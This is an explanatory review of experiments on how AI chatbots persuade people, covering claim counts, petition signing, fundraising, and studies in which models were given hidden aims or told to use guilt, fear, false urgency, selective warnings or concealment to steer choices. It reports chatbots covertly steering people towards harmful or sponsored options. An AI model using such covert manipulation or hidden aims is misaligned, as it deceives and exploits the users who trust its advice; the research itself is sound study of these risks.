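Hackenburg and colleagues found in their 2026 data that the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words when both were analysed together. That counts against the idea that people respond mainly to the amount of text. People could still be using the number of claims as a cue, such as by noticing how many figures a reply contains. Confident wording is a less likely explanation. The AI used fewer emphatic words than the humans did, though also fewer hedges, and adjusting for these differences didn't reduce its persuasive advantage.

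In *Just the Facts*, three versions of the debunking conversation averaged 17.7, 26.2 and 33.4 claims but lowered belief by similar amounts. Costello and colleagues suggest that the effect may depend on the right counterevidence rather than the volume of facts.

But if doubling the number of claims adds only about 2.6 points, as the 2026 political experiments suggest, their experiment was too small to detect that difference reliably.

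The debunking chatbot also knew why each person believed the theory, which could matter because it let the chatbot begin with the most relevant evidence. A chatbot that doesn't know what matters to a listener needs more attempts. If each claim had a 5% chance of being one that mattered to the listener, 12 claims would include at least one 46% of the time, and 37 claims would 85% of the time. This would also explain why extra claims add less and less. However, giving GPT-4o people's ratings and reasons in advance added only 0.6 points in the 2025 political experiments, less than one would expect if persuasion depended mostly on finding the right claim.

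Accurate and inaccurate claims are equally persuasive, but this doesn't tell us much about whether people weigh reasons. People mostly can't recognise the false claims, so both careful and careless listeners would respond to true and false claims alike. If people could recognise them, the result would be strong evidence that they weren't weighing reasons.

How the effects faded is a little more informative. If AI was more persuasive because people had no chance to evaluate its claims, its effects should have faded faster than those of human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 14% of AI's effect remained five to ten months later, compared with 5% of the humans', and AI was still 1.5 points ahead. The human figure is very uncertain, but the result gives no reason to think that AI's persuasion was shallower.

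There is also some evidence that people had room to object. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, participants who saw the chatbot's instructions reported arguing against its claims more, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, even though its messages were no shorter or slower for them. So participants who didn't see the instructions may have lacked a reason to object more than they lacked the opportunity. But some participants may still have struggled to keep up, and the researchers measured this resistance only after the final opinion rating, so they can't show that it caused the smaller shift in opinion.

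### Are people good judges of arguments?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier has made the best-known case that people are not gullible, most fully in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*. In his view, people compare what they hear with what they already believe, assess the arguments, and look for signs that the speaker is competent and means well. They tend to reject messages that fail these checks. In 2011, Mercier and the anthropologist Dan Sperber argued that human reasoning evolved for argument, which would make people lazy about defending their own opinions but fairly demanding about other people's reasons.

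Much of the evidence on chatbots fits this view. Messages without facts or reasons persuaded people much less, and most people who had been misled about a conspiracy theory changed their minds again when a second chatbot corrected the claims.

The updates are also clearly too small for people to be treating each claim as independent, trustworthy evidence. Suppose 37 claims move someone from 50 to 63 on the agreement scale, roughly the average effect in the 2026 experiments. If the rating were a probability, the odds would rise from 1 to about 1.7, so each claim would have multiplied them by only about 1.014. Agreement with a policy isn't really a probability, because it also depends on values, but that doesn't change the conclusion.

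That caution could come from good judgment or from not taking in most of the claims. People have limited attention, and a chatbot can produce polished claims faster than anyone can check them. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a rapid stream of claims could leave people unable to tell which ones matter most. Mercier's checks also require some knowledge to compare a claim with. Maya can reject a claim that contradicts what she knows about her street, but she has no similar knowledge for judging an injury figure from another city. A chatbot also gives few of the signs people use to recognise a dishonest speaker.

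So the experiments support Mercier best where people can assess the arguments themselves. They give much less reason to trust people's judgment when evidence is missing or figures are false, the errors that matter most in the Bayesian calculation. Costello and colleagues also cite Mercier's 2020 book for the idea that conspiracy beliefs can be social commitments instead of attempts to find the truth. Many believers in their experiments responded to evidence, which is awkward for that idea.

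### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers would need to vary the number, quality and speed of claims separately to find out why making more claims is more persuasive. A chatbot could make either five or 30 claims that independent judges had already rated as strong or weak. It could deliver them in long replies or one at a time, pausing for the listener to answer each one. Researchers could add neutral text to keep the total length the same.

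| Why more claims might persuade | Add strong claims | Add weak claims | Pause after each claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds a reason | Effect grows | Little change | Little change |
| One of them may matter to the listener | Effect grows, then levels off | Little change | Little change |
| The number is a cue | Effect grows | Effect grows about as much | Little change |
| People can't object to them all | Effect grows | Effect grows | Benefit of extra weak claims shrinks |

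Two more conditions would make the test more informative. In one, participants would say which considerations matter most to them, then hear only the five most relevant claims. If those worked as well as 30, the better explanation would be that a longer list is more likely to include a claim that matters to the listener. In the other, participants would hear five claims and read that the chatbot had 25 more. If knowing about the other 25 persuaded people as much as hearing them, people would be responding to the number of claims itself.

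The experiment would need roughly 12,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that adding strong claims raises ratings by 2 points more than adding weak ones. This estimate assumes that ratings vary as much as they did in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, by about 20 points after adjusting for people's starting opinions. The 2025 political experiments had far more participants.

No published experiment with AI appears to have varied all three features separately. The restricted model in the 2026 experiments was both slower and briefer. Older research on written messages includes partial precedents. In *Style Versus Substance*, for example, Sparks and Areni varied the quality of the arguments, the forcefulness of the language and how long people had to read, but not the number of arguments. Costello and colleagues have called for experiments that vary the amount of evidence along with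 its selection, specificity, sourcing, framing and personalization.

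## Do emotional pressure, hidden aims or bias-based tactics work?

The evidence that chatbots persuade through facts comes mostly from studies that measure opinions. When Costello and colleagues took the facts out of conversations about conspiracy theories, for example, most of the fall in belief disappeared. But the tactics that change a survey rating may not be the ones that get someone to sign a petition, give money or choose a product. Someone who already supports a cause may need a push to act more than another statistic.

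The opinion experiments also rarely tested exploitation fairly, because the researchers usually told the models to inform people or to be positive and respectful. Other experiments have measured what people do, and in some of them researchers told the models to hide their aims or manipulate people.

### Signing petitions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Participants talked for about seven minutes with one of several models, including GPT-4.1, Grok 4 and, in the second experiment, Claude Opus 4.6. Without revealing its aim, the model tried to persuade them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition or the treatment of pigs. To sign, they had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive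 emails from the organisation behind the petition. The control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic and then had the same chance to sign.

In the first experiment, the conversation made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition. They also gave the organisation about 8p more of a bonus worth between 50p and £4. They worked slightly harder at a tedious clicking task that raised money, but this result depended on a single petition about child poverty. When they could switch the money they had raised to another charity, they were 11.3 points more likely to stay with the original one.

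In the second experiment, which used newer models and different instructions, the increase in signing was 19.7 points.

### Facts about the issue changed opinions more than actions

The second experiment compared eight strategies. The results below come from that experiment, illustrated with invented examples in which a campaign wants Maya to sign a petition for the 20 mph limit.

| Strategy | What the model might do with Maya | Increase in signing, in percentage points |
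|---|---|---|
| All strategies combined | Choose freely among the strategies below | 23.7 |
| Action plan | Ask her exactly when and where she will sign | 21.2 |
| Growing commitments | Get her to agree that children's safety matters, then that she would act on it, then to promise to sign | 20.6 |
| Emotion | Describe an injured child to stir her empathy and outrage | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Identity | Tell her that she is someone who acts on her values | 16.2 to 20.6 |
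| Anticipated regret | Ask how she would feel later if she had done nothing | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Facts about impact | Show her how a signature can help change a speed limit | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | Explain how a car's speed affects injuries | 16.2 |

Facts about the issue were the least effective way to get signatures, although they were among the best at changing opinions. Similarly, in the first experiment, issue facts raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random selection of other prompts, but both increased signing by about the same amount (12 and 13 percentage points).

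Facts about the impact of signing did somewhat better than facts about the issue, but by less than 4.4 points. With about 1,000 people per strategy, the margin of error on a difference between two strategies is roughly 4 points, so the experiment gives only weak evidence that one kind of fact works better than the other. The combined strategy beat issue facts by 7.5 points, which is stronger evidence of a real difference.

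Hackenburg and colleagues also checked whether the chatbot versions that changed opinions most produced the most signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. How much people felt they had learned was strongly correlated with changes in opinion (0.87 and 0.85) but not with signing (−0.15 and −0.16).

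The researchers conclude that changing people's minds and getting them to act depend on different mechanisms. That may be right, but the correlations are very uncertain because there are so few data points. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval is about −0.5 to 0.5 for the first correlation and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second. The strategies also differed fairly little in how many signatures they produced, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

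The results also don't show that facts are useless for getting people to act, since issue facts had about two-thirds as large an effect as the combined strategy. The other strategies didn't rule out facts, so a model told to stir up emotion could have cited some too. Every strategy also gave people several minutes to think about the cause and asked them to sign, which the control conversation didn't. Adding a group that only read a description of the petition and a polite request to sign would show how much of the effect depended on persuasion.

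### Is a push to act exploitation?

The petition conversations changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, but increased signing mainly among existing supporters. Vargiu and Nai point out that chatbots in the election experiments were better at winning over opponents than at mobilising supporters. These findings are compatible because the election experiments measured preferences or intentions, while the petition experiments measured an action.

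If Maya supports the lower limit but never gets round to signing, asking her when she will do it helps her act on her own opinion. She would probably still approve after learning how the technique worked. Getting her to make larger and larger commitments is closer to exploitation, because it relies on her wish to seem consistent, which could lead her to support a bad cause as easily as a good one.

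But all the petitions came from established campaigning organisations, and the experiments didn't vary how good the reasons for signing were, so they can't show whether growing commitments would have worked equally well with bad reasons. Growing commitments also worked no better than an action plan, which seems much less objectionable.

### The fundraising contest

Hackenburg and colleagues tested real donations in their 2026 experiments comparing AI with skilled humans. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They compared the canvassers with Claude Opus 4.6, telling the model to give concrete facts about how individual donations to the charity lead to measurable results. After a text conversation that typically lasted ten minutes, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

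Compared with a control conversation, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3% of the bonus (95% interval 16.6% to 26.0%), or about 21p. The canvassers raised it by 6.6% (1.5% to 11.6%). Claude persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave after Claude's appeal gave more on average.

Although the researchers had told Claude to use facts about impact, participants also rated it higher than the canvassers for stirring emotion, making them anticipate regret and appealing to their identity. Claude's largest advantages, on a 100-point scale, were for helping participants plan how to act (15.0 points) and leading them towards a commitment (12.6), compared with 10.3 for using facts about impact.

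Claude may have used all these tactics without being told to, or, as the researchers suggest, people who felt convinced may have rated it highly on everything. Either way, the experiment shows that a model told to use facts can raise a lot of money, but not that the facts were the reason, because no other version of Claude tried to raise money with emotion alone or without facts.

About four and a half months later, participants received a new £1 bonus, and neither the earlier conversations with Claude nor those with canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. But a short-lived effect can still matter, because the charity keeps the money it has already received. Likewise, a scam can succeed even if the victim regrets it an hour later.

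### What happened when researchers told models to manipulate

In the most direct large test, run by Google DeepMind, Akbulut and colleagues studied Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, divided imaginary savings between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements.

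The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as getting people to favour the risky fund. In one version, they also told it to use specific manipulative cues, including guilt, fear and false urgency. In the other, they didn't mention these cues and told it not to invent information or deceive anyone.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained manipulative cues when the model was told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. The extra cues made no detectable difference to people's opinions of the policy or to their willingness to sign a petition or donate.

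The results were less clear on the other subjects. In the savings task, the instructions to manipulate led more people to strengthen a preference they already had, but did not lead more people to switch funds or risk a bonus on their choice. In the supplement task, more people switched when the model had been told to manipulate. But the model without those instructions was an unusually weak comparison in this task, strengthening fewer people's preferences than the control group's one-sided cards did.

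This is good evidence that adding manipulative tactics often achieves little when a model is already arguing for a goal. It's weaker evidence about how powerful the tactics could be, because about 70% of the policy replies contained none of them even when the model was told to use them. A model trained on what frightens or shames people might use these tactics much more effectively.

### A hidden aim with and without a list of tactics

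Sabour and colleagues had reported a similar result from a much smaller experiment with GPT-4o and 233 people. Participants read requests from a fictional user who wanted to buy a product, such as a fitness tracker, or deal with an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend. They rated four possible solutions, discussed them with a chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

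Of the four solutions, one was the best and three were harmful. A harmful product might look cheap but require a costly subscription, and a harmful response to a conflict might be to blame oneself for everything. One chatbot was neutral and tried to help. A second had a hidden aim of steering people towards one of the harmful options. A third had the same aim and a list of established manipulation tactics, such as charm, guilt trips and false urgency.

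| Chatbot | Switched to a harmful financial option | Switched to a harmful emotional option |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives different financial figures for two of the chatbots, 35.8% for the neutral one and 62.3% for the one with only a hidden aim. The hidden aim has a large effect in both sets of figures, so chance is unlikely to explain it, even with only about 40 people in each group.

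The experiment provides much less evidence about the list of tactics. Even if each person's decisions on the three requests are treated as independent and the financial and emotional results are combined, the 95% interval for the effect of adding the list runs from about −10 to +8 percentage points. The tactics could have noticeably helped or hurt the chatbot's performance without the experiment detecting it.

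The chatbot without the list could also use psychological tactics. It had the participant's personality test results and instructions to consider their emotions and vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy. The comparison therefore shows whether a list helps a model that is already looking for weaknesses to exploit. It doesn't show that the model would have done as well with arguments alone.

The participants were also choosing for somebody else in an imaginary situation. They might have checked the subscription terms more carefully if they had been spending their own money. So the study supports the claim that a chatbot with a hidden aim can steer people towards bad options, at least when little is at stake. It doesn't establish that psychological tactics are unnecessary.

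### Does guilt backfire?

Some evidence suggests that emotional pressure can make a model less persuasive. In the Google DeepMind experiments, people were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to guilt or fear, but more likely to in those where it maligned an out-group or made them doubt their surroundings.

In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, Petrova, Sokol and State (2026) used language models to label the strategies in each message of 1,017 text conversations in which one person asked another to donate to Save the Children. People donated in 32.7% of the conversations that included an attempt to make them feel guilty and in 56.0% of the others.

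This doesn't show that guilt reduced donations, because a persuader may turn to guilt only after the other person has started to refuse. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how positive and interested that person seemed, but that probably doesn't capture all of their reluctance. The conversations also contained almost no threats or urgency, so the study provides little evidence about harsher kinds of pressure.

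The petition experiment is better evidence because the researchers assigned the strategies at random. Appeals to emotion and to anticipated regret each increased signing by at least 16 percentage points compared with the control conversation. So emotional pressure can accompany a large effect, but it didn't clearly work better than the other strategies. Regret is also similar to guilt but not the same, and a blunter attempt to shame people might have backfired.

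### A shop assistant with a secret sponsor

Hidden aims have had some of their largest effects in shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans, all frequent eBook readers, to choose an eBook from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored". Participants used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

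| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and conceal that it was doing so | 40.7% |

If people had chosen at random, about 20% would have picked a sponsored book. Chatting with an AI made little difference on its own, but telling the AI to promote the sponsored books nearly tripled the share of people who chose one, compared with the search page. The models did not differ significantly.

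When there was no label, only 22.3% of people who talked to the promotional chatbot noticed any bias. Instructing the chatbot to conceal its aim reduced this to 14.6%, but also made it less persuasive. This is probably because it personalised its descriptions less and described the other books more fairly.

The chatbots praised sponsored books in nearly every conversation, but the best predictors of success were warnings about the other books and flat, brief descriptions of them. These are only associations, because the researchers didn't assign the tactics at random and a chatbot may have responded differently to shoppers who were already tempted. Still, they suggest that selective advice influenced shoppers more than enthusiasm did.

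Selective advice can be a form of paltering. A chatbot's warning that a novel starts slowly may be true, but it misleads shoppers if the chatbot gives such warnings mainly about unsponsored books. Because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, the chatbot's preference for them was no evidence of their quality, so shoppers who took it as honest advice were responding to something that only looked like evidence.

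Salvi and colleagues also came close to testing whether people would endorse the influence after learning about it. Participants could keep their book or take $1 instead, and they chose again after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored. Before the reveal, between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups. Afterwards, that share fell by about 5 percentage points among people who had talked to a chatbot that promoted books, and by 1.2 points among those who had used the search page.

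Most people who had kept a book therefore still wanted it. However, many of them had chosen a book that wasn't sponsored and had no reason to reconsider. If the whole fall came from people with sponsored books, and they had kept their books at the same rate as everyone else, nearly a quarter of them changed their minds. The stakes were also low, because the catalogue came from lists of readers' favourites and even an arbitrary recommendation was probably a decent book. A similar trick with a loan or a medicine might leave more people feeling cheated.

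### Eight weeks of covert political persuasion

A hidden aim had far less effect in a political experiment that resembled everyday use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second and third groups used an unmodified chatbot, and the third then had one openly persuasive conversation.

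Eight weeks with the covert chatbot shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a question with two possible answers. The single open conversation shifted it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

This does not mean that hiding an aim makes arguments less persuasive. The covert chatbot had to wait for people to raise the subject, and many probably rarely did. The open conversation focused on the policy, and because it came after the eight weeks, its effect may have had less time to fade. To isolate the effect of secrecy, researchers would have to use the same arguments for the same length of time and vary only whether people knew the aim. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr revealed a political chatbot's instructions, its effect fell by half, which suggests that concealment can help.

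The result is more useful as evidence of what a covert chatbot could achieve in practice. Velez and colleagues argue that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. Tadepalli likewise argues that there is no evidence so far that AI persuasion works outside studies.

Shopping is different because the customer raises the subject. Someone who asks for a book, a fund or a treatment has invited the chatbot to influence the decision, and often can't tell which options it left out. Hidden aims are therefore likely to have more effect when people ask for advice than when a chatbot has to steer them onto a topic.

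### Where exploitation remains untested

Researchers have so far shown that chatbots can exploit people's trust in an adviser to steer small or imaginary choices. This may count as psychological exploitation, since people accepted recommendations that had no good reason behind them, but trusting an adviser that seems helpful is not always a bias. The evidence that fear, guilt and similar tactics work is weaker. Adding them to a model that was already trying to persuade people usually made little difference, although they may do more to change actions than opinions.

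The largest gap is that none of the experiments above involved a long emotional relationship. Even the eight-week study tested only occasional arguments about economic policy. Some people talk to a chatbot every day as a friend, partner or counsellor. The chatbot could learn when they feel lonely, make its affection depend on what they do, or ask for something only after months of building trust. Akbulut and colleagues list mental health, companionship and romance among the settings that still need testing.

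Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone who reported a mental or physical health condition. This was a sensible precaution, but it removed some of the people who might be easiest for a chatbot to manipulate. Researchers also can't ethically cause serious harm to find out whether a tactic works, so their experiments use small bonuses, invented products and causes that do little damage. The evidence is therefore strongest for mild influence on people who are fairly secure.

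A safer way to study these relationships would be to remove pressure instead of adding it. If a companion app already made users feel guilty for leaving, researchers could randomly switch that behaviour off for some of them and measure how much time and money they spent. If they spent less, that would show the guilt had been working, without exposing anyone to more manipulation.
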